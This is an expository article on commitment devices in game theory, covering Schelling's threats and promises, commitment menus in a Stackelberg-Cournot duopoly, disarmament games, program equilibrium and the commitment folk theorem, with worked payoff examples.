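# Commitment devices in games: how the commitments on offer affect welfare

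## What a commitment does to a game

A commitment device is anything set up before a game begins that binds a player's later behaviour in a way the other players can see. Examples include a contract with a penalty clause, a bridge burnt behind an army, and a mandate that a negotiator has no authority to exceed. Game theorists study such devices because people who give up some of their own options often change what everyone else does, sometimes to general benefit and sometimes at another's expense. Which happens depends a good deal on what people can bind themselves to, who can do it and in what order.

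In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. A description of a game lists the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff in every outcome. A payoff is a number that is higher the more the player likes the outcome. The base game is the game as people would play it if nobody could commit.

### Two small games

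In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that pays a player most, given what the others do. Here defecting is always the best response, because it pays 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone, and this game has only one, in which both defect and get 1 each. Both would prefer mutual cooperation, and moving there would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. It would also raise total welfare, the sum of the payoffs, from 2 to 4. That sum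 includes only the players' payoffs. If Row and Column are two firms and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, their customers pay for the improvement. The customers are outsiders, people whom the outcome affects but who cannot commit to anything in the game.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight for each other.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
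| Row goes straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver now does best by going straight if the other swerves and swerving if the other goes straight. So there are two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise, going straight with probability one third. Each then has an expected payoff of 8/3, or about 2.67, and they crash one time in nine.

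A player's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. It is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting guarantees it, and 2 in Chicken, where swerving does. No equilibrium of a base game gives a player less than its security level, but a player who has made a commitment can get less, because the commitment may rule out the action that guarantees that payoff.

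An unconditional commitment binds Row to one action whatever Column does. It is useless in the prisoner's dilemma. If Row commits to cooperate, Column still does best by defecting, and Row gets 0 instead of 1. Committing to defect changes nothing. If both players committed to cooperate, they would get 2 each, but neither has a reason to commit, because a player who stays free gets 3 against a committed cooperator. A commitment to cooperate only if the other player does so can be useful.

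In Chicken, if only Row visibly commits to going straight, Column chooses between 2 for swerving and 0 for going straight, so Column swerves and Row gets 4. Total welfare rises from about 5.33 in the randomised equilibrium to 6, because the players no longer risk a crash. This is not a Pareto improvement, because Column's payoff falls from 2.67 to 2. If both players commit to going straight at the same moment, each gets 0, which is below the security level of 2 that either could have guaranteed by swerving.

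### Why fewer options can help

The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the classic account of what a commitment does to a game. He considered bargaining over a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, where each side concedes only because it expects the other not to. In this situation, he wrote, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

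His main example is the sale of a house. The seller knows it is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer just says he won't go higher, the seller has little reason to believe him, because he plainly would. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would now really refuse to pay more, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop makes the same kind of commitment. In both cases the committed party leaves the other with the last chance to avoid a result that is bad for both.

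Suppose Column moves second in Chicken, after seeing what Row does, and announces that it will go straight regardless. If Row believes this and swerves, the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is empty, because if Row went straight, Column would rather swerve and get 2 than crash. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a later refinement of Nash equilibrium, rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to remain an equilibrium after every possible earlier move. A commitment device lets Column make the threat credible.

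Schelling distinguished several things a player might bind itself to. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) an ordinary commitment fixes a course of action, whereas a threat fixes a reaction: the threatener will do something it would rather not do, if the other player does the wrong thing. One of his examples has a column player who moves first and picks a column expecting to earn 2, because the row player's sensible reply leaves them with 2 and 1. The row player commits beforehand to answer that column with the reply that gives both of them 0. The column player's other option is worth 1 to it, so it takes that. Nothing here requires that the threatened act hurt the victim more than the threatener. (Telling a trespasser that one will call the police, when one would want to anyway, Schelling preferred to call a warning.)

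A promise also binds a player to something it would later prefer not to do, but for the other side's benefit. People need promises wherever an agreement leaves someone a reason to cheat. Schelling's starkest case is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to inform. Both would gain, but they may find no way to make the oath binding. In the prisoner's dilemma, too, both players would gain from an agreement they have no way to enforce. Schelling noted that if they choose at the same time, both must be able to make enforceable promises; if they move in turn, it is enough that the second can.

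Threats and promises differ in two further ways that matter for welfare. Someone whose threat works doesn't have to carry it out and so loses nothing by it, but someone whose promise works has to keep it. The recipient of a promise may also release the promiser, whereas a threat would have no force if its victim could release the threatener. But a threat to punish disobedience often fails unless it comes with a promise to spare those who obey, so Schelling ended up treating threats and promises as aspects of one tactic.

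### Binding, visible and in time

Schelling himself pointed out a weakness in the bet on the house. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. If everyone involved can negotiate together, the old bargaining range returns. A commitment is binding only if nobody with an interest in undoing it can do so cheaply. Bets with many different people would be harder to cancel.

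The penalty must also be large enough. Suppose that in Chicken, Row announces that it will go straight and will pay a fine if it swerves. If Column goes straight, Row gets 0 by crashing and 2 minus the fine by swerving, so the announcement is credible only if the fine exceeds 2. With a smaller fine, Column can still go straight and expect Row to swerve and pay the fine.

The effect of a commitment also depends on its timing. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. The first person to make an offer with those words wins. But if the parties bargain by letter, and each letter binds its writer once signed, two letters can cross in the post and bind both writers to incompatible demands. Someone known to be unreachable then has an advantage, because news of the other's commitment cannot deter him. Committing first also protects traffic police who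 carry numbered tickets that cannot be altered. If an officer writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, the driver's threats cannot prevent the ticket.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second mover observes removes the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game modelled on a market in which one firm, the Stackelberg leader, sets its output before its rival. A leader chooses S or C, and a follower then does the same. If both choose S, the leader earns 4.80 and the follower 2.40; if both choose C, they earn 3.20 and 4.80. The follower always does best by matching the leader's choice, so with perfect observation the leader picks S. If the follower instead sees the wrong letter one time in a hundred, a follower who is certain that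 the leader chose S will treat any C it sees as an error and play S regardless. But the leader could then earn 6.40 instead of 4.80 by switching to C, so both playing S is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomising is for both to play C, as they would if nobody moved first.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on leaving out randomised strategies. With them, there is always an equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. An experiment by Huck and Müller supported them. At each noise level, 20 leaders played five rounds, each time against a new follower. With 1% noise, 13 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. The groups were small and made up of economics students, but their choices moved in the opposite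 direction from what Bagwell's result would suggest.

A cost of observing the leader's action may be a more serious problem than noisy observation. According to *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013), in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a little to observe the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were invisible. This is because a follower who is already certain what the leader will do has no reason to pay to observe it.

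### What a designer can vary

Formally, adding commitments turns the base game into a two-stage game. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage in which each player picks a commitment from its commitment space, the set it may choose from, and a second in which each player picks an action in light of everyone's commitments. Almost everything that follows depends on what is in that set and on the rules for choosing from it.

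The simplest commitment spaces let players commit only to single actions. In *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006), two players can instead commit to ranges of actions, as when a candidate promises not to raise taxes by more than some percentage. Both players simultaneously rule out some of their actions and then choose from the rest. This makes many more outcomes possible than all-or-nothing commitments do. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) shows that ruling out strategies can produce efficient results even in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, where a strategy is a plan for responding to earlier rounds. Other spaces contain conditional commitments, which depend on what others do or commit to, or side payments, which are binding promises to pay another player if a stated outcome occurs. Some also let players hand their decision to a mediator, a third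 party that acts for them under a published rule.

Whether players may decline to commit also matters. If both players of Chicken had to commit to a single action at the same time, the commitment stage would be Chicken again. The option to decline lets one of them wait and respond to the other. The power to commit can also hurt a player, even one who never wants to use it. A voter who could prove how he voted could sell his vote, but he could also be bullied into a particular choice. In Schelling's example, the compulsory secret ballot protects him by making it impossible for him to commit to a vote.

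The remaining choice is how large to make the commitment. A fine on swerving has to be large to have any effect, but small commitments can greatly change the outcome when players make them in sequence. *An Essay on Bargaining* describes two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did, but who distrust each other. If they give in instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) proves a related result. Starting from almost any Nash equilibrium, sequences of small commitments can support any division of the maximum total welfare that leaves every player strictly better off than at that equilibrium.

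### The best equilibrium and the worst

"Can support" is a claim about one equilibrium among possibly many, and a commitment space can improve the best equilibrium while making the worst one worse. Suppose that in Chicken both players choose simultaneously whether to commit to going straight or stay free, and that they play the randomised equilibrium if both stay free. In some equilibria exactly one player commits, and total welfare is 6, the highest in the table. In another, each player commits with probability two fifths, and they crash one time in five. Each player then expects 2.4, so total welfare is 4.8, lower than in any equilibrium of the base game.

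That example needs players who randomise over whether to commit, but Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, found the same kind of damage without randomisation. In these games, an informed party advises an uninformed one. For example, a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is sound might advise a customer who is deciding whether to buy it. Either may promise payments that depend on how things turn out, such as a refund or a tip. When both make their promises at once, total welfare can be lower than in any equilibrium of the original game, even though each promise is the unique best reply to the other.

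Welfare also depends on who commits first. If the adviser does, total welfare is always at least as high as the best fixed decision would give without any advice, but in some games no equilibrium is efficient. If the customer commits first, there is always an equilibrium with the highest possible welfare, but the worst equilibrium can be worse than before.

When players can commit to ranges of actions, the worst equilibrium outcome cannot get better. Bade and colleagues showed that every Nash equilibrium of the base game survives, since each player can commit to exactly the action it would have taken anyway. Even the best outcomes are inefficient except in knife-edge cases, though *Bilateral commitment* (2009), the published version of the work, confirms that in some games the players can reach an outcome better than every equilibrium they had before. Because the old equilibria are still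 there, we cannot tell from the list of possible equilibria whether the players will reach the better outcome.

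## A market leader offered different menus of commitments

A company with a patent on a new drug may have years before a rival enters the market. The plant it builds in that time narrows the range of quantities it can later produce but doesn't fix the exact amount. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) models such a firm as a leader choosing from a menu. Each item on the menu is a set of quantities, and together the items cover everything the leader could produce. The leader publicly picks one item. Then it and a second firm, the follower, choose their quantities at the same time, and the leader has to stay within the set it picked. The leader doesn't write the menu, and it can decline to commit only if one of the items contains every quantity it could produce.

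Two menus reproduce the textbook models of a market with two firms. The Cournot menu has a single item containing every quantity, so the leader commits to nothing and the firms choose their quantities at the same time. The Stackelberg menu lists every quantity as a separate item, so the leader can commit to an exact output before the follower chooses. Bizzotto and colleagues asked what can happen under all the other menus.

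### The market

In their main example the firms are identical. The leader produces x and the follower y, and both sell at a price of 4 − Q, where Q is their combined output. Producing a quantity q costs 3q − 0.4q², so each extra unit costs less than the one before. The leader's profit is its revenue minus its cost:

x(4 − x − y) − (3x − 0.4x²) = x − xy − 0.6x²

Similarly, the follower's profit is y − xy − 0.6y². Neither firm would produce more than 5/3, because above that level it would lose money even without a rival.

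The follower's marginal profit is 1 − x − 1.2y, which is zero at its best response, y = 5(1 − x)/6. The follower therefore cuts its output by five sixths of a unit for each unit the leader adds, until x reaches 1 and the follower produces nothing. A firm producing its best response y earns 0.6y².

On the Cournot menu, both firms best respond to each other, so x = 5(1 − x)/6 and each produces 5/11. Each earns 0.6 × (5/11)², or about 0.124. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay, is Q²/2 in this market, or about 0.413. Total welfare for the buyers and both firms is about 0.661.

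On the Stackelberg menu, the leader can work out the follower's response to each commitment x. Given that response, the leader's profit is x/6 + 7x²/30, which rises until x = 1. Above 1, the follower is out of the market and the leader's profit is x − 0.6x², which falls as x increases. The leader therefore commits to 1 and earns 0.4. A monopolist with no potential rival would produce only 5/6 and earn about 0.417, so the leader produces the extra 1/6 purely to keep the follower out. Consumer surplus is 0.5 and total welfare is 0.9. The follower loses all the profit it earned under Cournot, so the outcome is not a Pareto improvement over Cournot.

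The table adds two further menus, one that splits the range at 3/2 and one with a gap in one of its items.

| Menu | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot | 5/11 | 5/11 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.413 | 0.661 |
| Stackelberg | 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Split at 3/2 | 3/2 | 0 | 0.150 | 0 | 1.125 | 1.275 |
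| Gap | 1/3 | 5/9 | 0.081 | 0.185 | 0.395 | 0.662 |

### Making the leader produce more

The split menu has two items: all quantities below 3/2, and all quantities from 3/2 up. If the leader picks the lower item, both firms can still play as usual, so each produces 5/11 and the leader earns 0.124. If it picks the upper item, the follower knows the leader will produce at least 3/2 and stays out. The leader would then prefer the monopoly output of 5/6, but it must produce at least 3/2, so it produces exactly that and earns 1.5 − 0.6 × 2.25 = 0.15. This is more than 0.124, so the leader picks the upper item.

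Buyers' surplus is more than twice what it is on the Stackelberg menu, because the leader can keep its rival out only by flooding the market. The leader would commit to exactly 1 if it could. A designer can raise the split only to about 1.53, because above that the leader would earn less than its Cournot profit on the upper item and would pick the lower one instead.

Bizzotto and colleagues proved that this pattern holds throughout their family of duopolies, whatever the returns to scale and however similar the two products. Consumer surplus and total welfare are highest when the leader produces the most that any menu can make it produce. The leader always does best with the Stackelberg menu. The two firms' joint profit is highest with the Cournot menu when large-scale production saves little, and with the Stackelberg menu when it saves as much as in this example.

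### How a menu can hurt the leader

With the split menu, the leader still earns more than it would without any commitment, but with the gap menu it can earn less. One item on the gap menu contains the quantities from just above 1/8 up to 1/3, and the other contains those from 0 to 1/8 and those above 1/3.

If the leader picks the item that ends at 1/3, it would like to produce more, but 1/3 is the most the item allows, so it produces 1/3. The follower produces 5/9, and the leader earns 0.081.

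The item with the gap includes 5/11, so the firms might play the Cournot outcome there. But suppose the follower expects the leader to produce only 1/8 and so produces 35/48, or about 0.73. The leader's best response would be about 0.23, which lies in the gap. Of the quantities it may choose, 1/8 earns it about 0.0245 and anything above 1/3 earns less than 0.0237, so it produces 1/8, as the follower expected. A leader that foresees this chooses the other item and earns 0.081, a third less than its Cournot profit. Compared with the Cournot outcome, the follower gains 0.061, the leader loses 0.042 and the buyers lose 0.018, so total welfare barely changes.

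The leader can't suffer this way if the menu divides the range into intervals without gaps or overlaps. Within an interval, the leader can produce slightly more than the follower expects unless the expected quantity is at the top, and slightly less unless it is at the bottom. In the interval that contains 5/11, the leader wants to produce more than expected if the follower expects less than 5/11, and less than expected if the follower expects more. The only equilibrium in that interval is therefore 5/11, so the leader can guarantee itself the Cournot profit by choosing it.

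When a market has several Cournot outcomes, the argument needs another step. Suppose the leader ends up at the top of some interval and wants to go higher. In the next interval up, it either reaches a Cournot outcome or ends up at the top again, still wanting to go higher. The leader can't go above the top of the whole range, so some interval must lead to a Cournot outcome. The leader could choose that interval, so it never earns less than its lowest Cournot profit.

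This guarantee can fail when the intervals overlap and there are several Cournot outcomes. In another of the paper's examples, which could describe two firms that want to build their plants close together, the leader chooses a location between 0 and 1 and earns 0.5 at each of the three Cournot outcomes. The menu consists of two intervals, 0 to 3/4 and 1/4 to 1. If the follower expects the leader to choose 3/4 from the first interval and 1/4 from the second, the leader earns about 0.34 whichever interval it commits to.

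In markets with one Cournot outcome, only menu items with gaps can cause this harm. A sufficient condition for them to do so is that the firms react strongly to each other, meaning that the product of their best-response slopes at the Cournot outcome exceeds one half. The duopoly meets this condition because both slopes are −5/6, which gives a product of 25/36.

If items are added to a menu, the leader does at least as well in every equilibrium as in the worst of the old ones. For example, if the gap menu also offered the whole range, the leader could choose that and be sure of 0.124. But replacing an item with smaller pieces can hurt the leader, who then has to commit to something narrower. The Cournot menu contains only the whole range, so every other menu replaces it with smaller pieces.

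The harm also depends on what the firms expect. The gap menu has a second equilibrium, in which the leader picks the item with the gap and both firms produce 5/11. If the firms always played the continuation that was best for the leader, the leader would never earn less than its Cournot profit. Bizzotto and colleagues considered whether a follower might abandon the bad expectation by reasoning that the leader would not have given up a safe 0.081 only to earn 0.0245. This reasoning rules out some of the bad equilibria, but not all.

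A designer who wants high output could use the same kind of threat. With the right gap in the menu, there is an equilibrium where the leader produces about 1.60 and total welfare is about 1.34, the highest any menu can support. The leader accepts a profit of 0.064 because it expects to earn even less if it picks the item with the gap. But the Cournot outcome is also an equilibrium on that item, and if the leader expects it, total welfare falls back to 0.661. The split at 3/2 gives slightly less welfare but has only one equilibrium, which seems a good compromise for a designer who can't control what firms expect of each other.

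### Choosing what the follower sees

Few regulators could give a firm a list of the promises it may make, but they might more easily control what its rivals learn. Suppose the leader produces whatever quantity it likes, and an inspector then tells the follower only which item of the menu contains that quantity. Bizzotto and colleagues proved that, for any menu whose items don't overlap, this game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the one in which the leader picks an item.

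So an inspector who reports only whether output has reached 3/2 can make the leader produce 3/2. The leader would rather produce 5/6, but the follower would then learn only that output had fallen short of 3/2. It would assume the leader had produced 5/11 and produce 5/11 itself, and the leader could earn no more than 0.124. Total welfare is 1.275 with the yes-or-no report, 0.9 if the follower sees the exact quantity, and 0.661 if it sees nothing.

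The equivalence requires the follower to assume, when it gets an unexpected report, that the leader chose its best quantity within the reported set, given how the follower responds. Otherwise, the follower could believe that the leader had chosen a quantity against the leader's own interest.

The inspector must also never make a mistake. If any report can follow any quantity, however rarely, Bagwell's result applies, and the Cournot outcome is the only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises. On the Stackelberg menu, a leader whose rival ignored the reports could raise its profit from 0.4 to 0.417 by cutting its output from 1 to 5/6. On the split menu, switching to 5/6 would raise its profit by far more, from 0.15 to 0.417.

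*Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) lists Bagwell's assumptions. The leader has finitely many quantities to choose from, the follower can receive finitely many signals, and the same signals are possible whatever quantity the leader chooses. If some signals can never follow some quantities, a signal may reveal that the leader has deviated. Maggi (1999) extended the analysis to firms that can choose any quantity and let the possible signals vary with the leader's quantity. Building on Maggi, the 2026 paper finds a noisy duopoly in which the leader keeps its first-mover advantage for some parameter values.

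Another result supports Van Damme and Hurkens' reply that the advantage survives if firms may randomise. According to *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023), Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) showed that the Stackelberg outcome has a non-zero index. The index is a number attached to an equilibrium, and when it isn't zero, the game still has an equilibrium nearby after any small change in the payoffs. Adding a little noise is such a change when the game is written as a table of complete strategies.

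A leader that commits to randomise faces a further difficulty, because one observed action reveals little about the probabilities behind it. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) examines followers who see only a limited sample of the leader's past play. In one example, the commitment that would be ideal under perfect observation loses all its advantage. In another, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the leader does better than under perfect observation because the sample sometimes misleads the follower. This extra gain shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

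### Players who choose what to give up

The leader in the duopoly could not choose its menu of commitments. In the games of Renou and of Bade and colleagues, both players decide which actions, if any, to rule out. In Bade and colleagues' games, each player chooses a number from a range and can commit to any interval within it.

They proved that in equilibrium at least one player best responds to the other. Suppose neither does. Then each plays an endpoint of its own interval and would prefer to go past it. If one player had instead committed to a single number slightly closer to its best response, the other would still have wanted to go past the same endpoint, so it would have stayed there. The first player would have gained, so the original commitments weren't an equilibrium.

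Every outcome that such commitments can support therefore looks like one player leading and the other following. The leader commits to a single action, and the follower rules out every action on one side of its best response to that action. Extra rounds of commitment do not support any further outcomes.

Commitments can leave both players better off than in every Nash equilibrium of the base game. The easy case is a game in which both would gain if one simply moved first. For example, two governments competing for mobile capital undercut each other, so both end up with taxes too low to pay for the public services they want. If one commits to a higher rate, the other raises its own rate too, though by less, and both gain. The follower gains more, so each would rather the other went first. Bade and colleagues compared such commitments to treaties that set ranges, like the Kyoto Protocol's requirement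 to cut emissions by at least 5%.

If moving in turn doesn't help both players, committing to intervals seldom will. When each player's payoff only rises or only falls as the other's action increases, both can gain only if at least one player's best response rises over part of the range and falls over another. In the duopoly, a Stackelberg follower earns nothing and each firm always cuts back as the other expands, so the two firms can't both gain by committing to intervals.

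Bade and colleagues did find a game that passes. Each unit of player 1's action lowers player 2's payoff by 20. In the only Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses about 0.98 and the payoffs are 1.33 and −19.52. If player 2 alone could commit, it would choose the extreme action, 1. Player 1's best response would then be 0, which would leave it with nothing. Player 1 can prevent this by ruling out all actions below 8/9. Player 2 can then do no better than commit to 1/9, which keeps player 1 at 8/9, and the payoffs rise to 1.78 and −17.79.

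### Gaps that let firms collude

Two Cournot competitors can benefit from committing to sets of quantities with gaps, but not from committing to intervals. *Collusion without Patience* (Bizzotto and Hinnosaar, 2026) considers firms that build their own capacity and can also buy from an outside manufacturer with a minimum order size. A firm with little capacity can then sell a little or a lot, but nothing in between.

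They used a simpler duopoly, in which a firm selling q earns q(1 − Q), where Q is the two firms' total output. In the ordinary Cournot outcome, each firm sells 1/3 and earns 1/9. If the minimum order is 1/2, then in one equilibrium both firms build capacity for only 1/4, sell that amount, and earn 1/8 each. Their combined output of 1/2 is what a monopolist would choose.

Neither firm is best responding to the other, since each would rather sell 3/8 when its rival sells 1/4. But neither has enough capacity for that, and the outside manufacturer won't fill so small an order. A firm that ordered 1/2 would still earn 1/8, so it would gain nothing. Building more capacity at the start would lower a firm's profit, because its rival would see the larger plant and order 1/2. This threat is credible because ordering 1/2 is as profitable for the rival as selling 1/4. The firm with the larger plant would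 then sell 1/4 and earn 1/16.

Economists usually explain this kind of collusion by repeated dealings between patient firms, but these firms meet only once. Consumer surplus falls from 2/9 to 1/8, and total welfare, including consumers, falls from 4/9 to 3/8. The firms can also lose, because with a minimum order above 2/3 there is an equilibrium in which both restrict output even further and earn less than under Cournot. Most minimum orders also allow other equilibria, so the model shows only that firms can collude.

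### Giving up actions in turns

In games with a short list of actions, a player may rule out any of them. *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022) gives a small example. Row and Column each choose a or b. They get 2 each if both choose a, and 1 each if both choose b. If Row chooses b and Column chooses a, Row gets 3. Every other payoff is 0. Row always prefers b, and Column wants to match Row, so they play b and get 1 each. If Row gives up b, Column plays a, and both get 2. Giving up defection in the prisoner's dilemma fails because Column would still be tempted to defect.

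If both players face temptations, they may need several rounds. Ishii's larger example has five actions, from a to e, and one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose e and get 1 each. With one round of commitments and no randomising over them, the best they can reach is 2 each. With four rounds they can reach 9 for Row and 10 for Column, in these steps:

- Row gives up e, after which both would play d and get 2 each.
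- Column gives up d and e, which moves them to c, with payoffs of 3 and 4.
- Row gives up c and d, which moves them to b, with payoffs of 6 and 5.
- Column gives up b and c, so both play a and get 9 and 10.

If Column committed to *a* in a single round, Row would want to have kept *d* or *e*, either of which would give it 10 instead of 9. In the longer game, Row has already given up both by the time Column commits to *a*. Bade and colleagues' finding that extra rounds don't matter is therefore specific to intervals on a continuous range.

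Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, studied players who alternate in giving up actions. If players can remove only whole actions, deciding whether they can reach a given outcome is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as games grow. If they can also rule out particular ways of randomising, they can attain every desirable combination of payoffs, and Deng and Conitzer gave an efficient method for doing so approximately.

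The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section shows why small steps can succeed. Suppose each player can gradually commit to a higher minimum probability of cooperating. Raising this minimum by s lowers that player's payoff by s and raises the other player's by 2s. Row begins with a step of 0.19, and the players then alternate, each taking a step nine tenths as large as the one before. If either stops, the other stops too. Each step of size s therefore brings a reply worth 1.8s to the player who took it. In the limit, Row always cooperates and Column cooperates nine times in ten, with payoffs of 1.8 and 2.1 instead of 1 each. This works only if no step is known to be the last, because the player due to take that step would get nothing in return and would refuse. Small promises of payment can work in a similar way.

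Real disarmament usually removes a resource, such as a missile, which rules out every plan that would have used it. *Disarmament Games with Resource* models this directly and gets similar results. Determining which outcomes are reachable is again NP-complete, and all desirable outcomes are attainable if players can give up fractions of a resource.

Two results also rule out the bad equilibria. In *Sequential commitment games*, Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2017) studied games that unfold move by move, where players can commit in advance to what they would do at each point. They found that for two players who are never indifferent between outcomes, some order of commitments leaves only one subgame-perfect outcome, and that outcome is Pareto-efficient. The result fails with four players.

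In *Coordinating by Not Committing*, Dutta and Ishii (2013) let both players give up actions simultaneously, over a number of rounds that depends on the players' choices. They found a unique and efficient outcome in pure coordination games, and also in the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together but each can catch a hare alone. In both games the players agree on which outcome is best, and their only problem is being sure that the other will aim for it too.

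## Commitments that depend on the other player's commitment

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, if one player commits unconditionally to cooperate, the other does best by defecting. A player can avoid that risk by committing to cooperate only if the other makes the same commitment. If both do so, each gets 2. If one doesn't, the other is free to defect and will, so the player who declined to commit gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium.

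It is hard to define such a promise so that it always leads to one outcome. If each player commits to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both defect. If Row commits to match Column's action and Column commits to do the opposite of Row's, no pair of actions keeps both promises. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so that each shop's price would have to be $50 below the other's.

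In 1971 the game theorist Nigel Howard tried to avoid the circularity with an infinite hierarchy. On the lowest level players choose actions, and on each higher level they choose responses to the other player's rule one level down. Few people applied the model, perhaps because of its complexity. Later approaches are simpler because each promise depends on what the other player has promised rather than on what they end up doing.

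### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), players submit computer programs to act for them, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. This avoids circularity because the program only compares the texts and does not have to predict the other program's action. The program also contains no loops, so it always finishes.

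If both players submit this program, both get 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1.

The same idea works in any finite game with any number of players. For each player, the shared program contains a planned strategy and a punishment for submitting a different program. The punishment holds that player to the lowest payoff the others can impose. With two players, this payoff equals the player's security level. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as nobody gets less than this minimum.

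A weakness is that the programs' texts must match exactly. Two programs that differ by a single comment would defect against each other, even if both players meant to cooperate. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. When two copies meet, each may have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but eventually one simulated copy cooperates without simulating further, and each copy above it in the chain then cooperates too.

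With the payoffs used so far, an opponent that cooperates with probability p against this program earns 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p. If ε is below one half, the opponent does best by always cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

### Commitments that always lead to one outcome

Kalai and colleagues wanted one model to cover programs, advertisements, contracts and agents. Each player picks a device from a given set, and a fixed table lists the action that each device takes against each of the other player's devices, so every pair of devices leads to exactly one outcome. The two shops could meet this requirement by each posting a price and a rule that responds to the other's posted price. If both post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450.

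Another of their examples is a divorce in which the couple face a prisoner's dilemma. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who always defects, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Each can also do without a lawyer and simply cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, the game becomes:

| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | Cooperates alone | Defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
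| Flexible lawyer | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperates alone | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defects alone | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, and it is better if the other side hires one too. But if both hire tough lawyers, neither gains by switching, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

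Kalai and colleagues call a commitment space voluntary if each player can play the base game without a device, as the last two rows and columns allow. The definition also requires that the other player's device not depend on which action an uncommitted player chooses, so the flexible lawyer defects even against someone who cooperates without a device.

### The commitment folk theorem

The theorem concerns two-player games with finitely many actions, and lotteries over the cells of the payoff table that give each player an expected payoff of at least their security level. Kalai and colleagues proved that, in any such game, a single voluntary commitment space can support the expected payoffs of every such lottery, each in some Nash equilibrium. The theorem is named after the folk theorem for repeated games, which gives the same set of payoffs for patient players who play the game repeatedly.

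No equilibrium of a voluntary space can give a player less than its security level, because the player could decline to commit and play the strategy that guarantees that level. Without that option, players could do much worse. For example, two drivers in Chicken who had to commit to going straight would be certain to crash.

The proof uses devices with three parts: a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both players name the same lottery, the fractional part of the sum of their two numbers determines which outcome is drawn. If they name different lotteries, each plays its fallback action. A player who doesn't want to commit leaves the lottery blank, and then both play their fallbacks.

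One of the paper's examples shows why the players need a lottery:

| | Column fights | Column gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Row fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Row gives way | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can guarantee itself 2 by fighting, and no cell gives both more than that. But if they tossed a coin to decide who gives way, each could expect 5. So both name that lottery, pick their numbers at random, and choose fighting as their fallback. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, they add up to 1.3. The fractional part, 0.3, is below one half, so Row fights and Column gives way.

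Neither player can bias the draw, because if one picks its number at random, every result is equally likely whatever number the other picks. If Row names another lottery, Column fights and Row gets at most 2.

Tennenholtz's programs can't do as well here, because they randomise independently and sometimes make both players fight or both give way. The highest equal payoff they can give is 3.125 each, when each player fights with probability five eighths.

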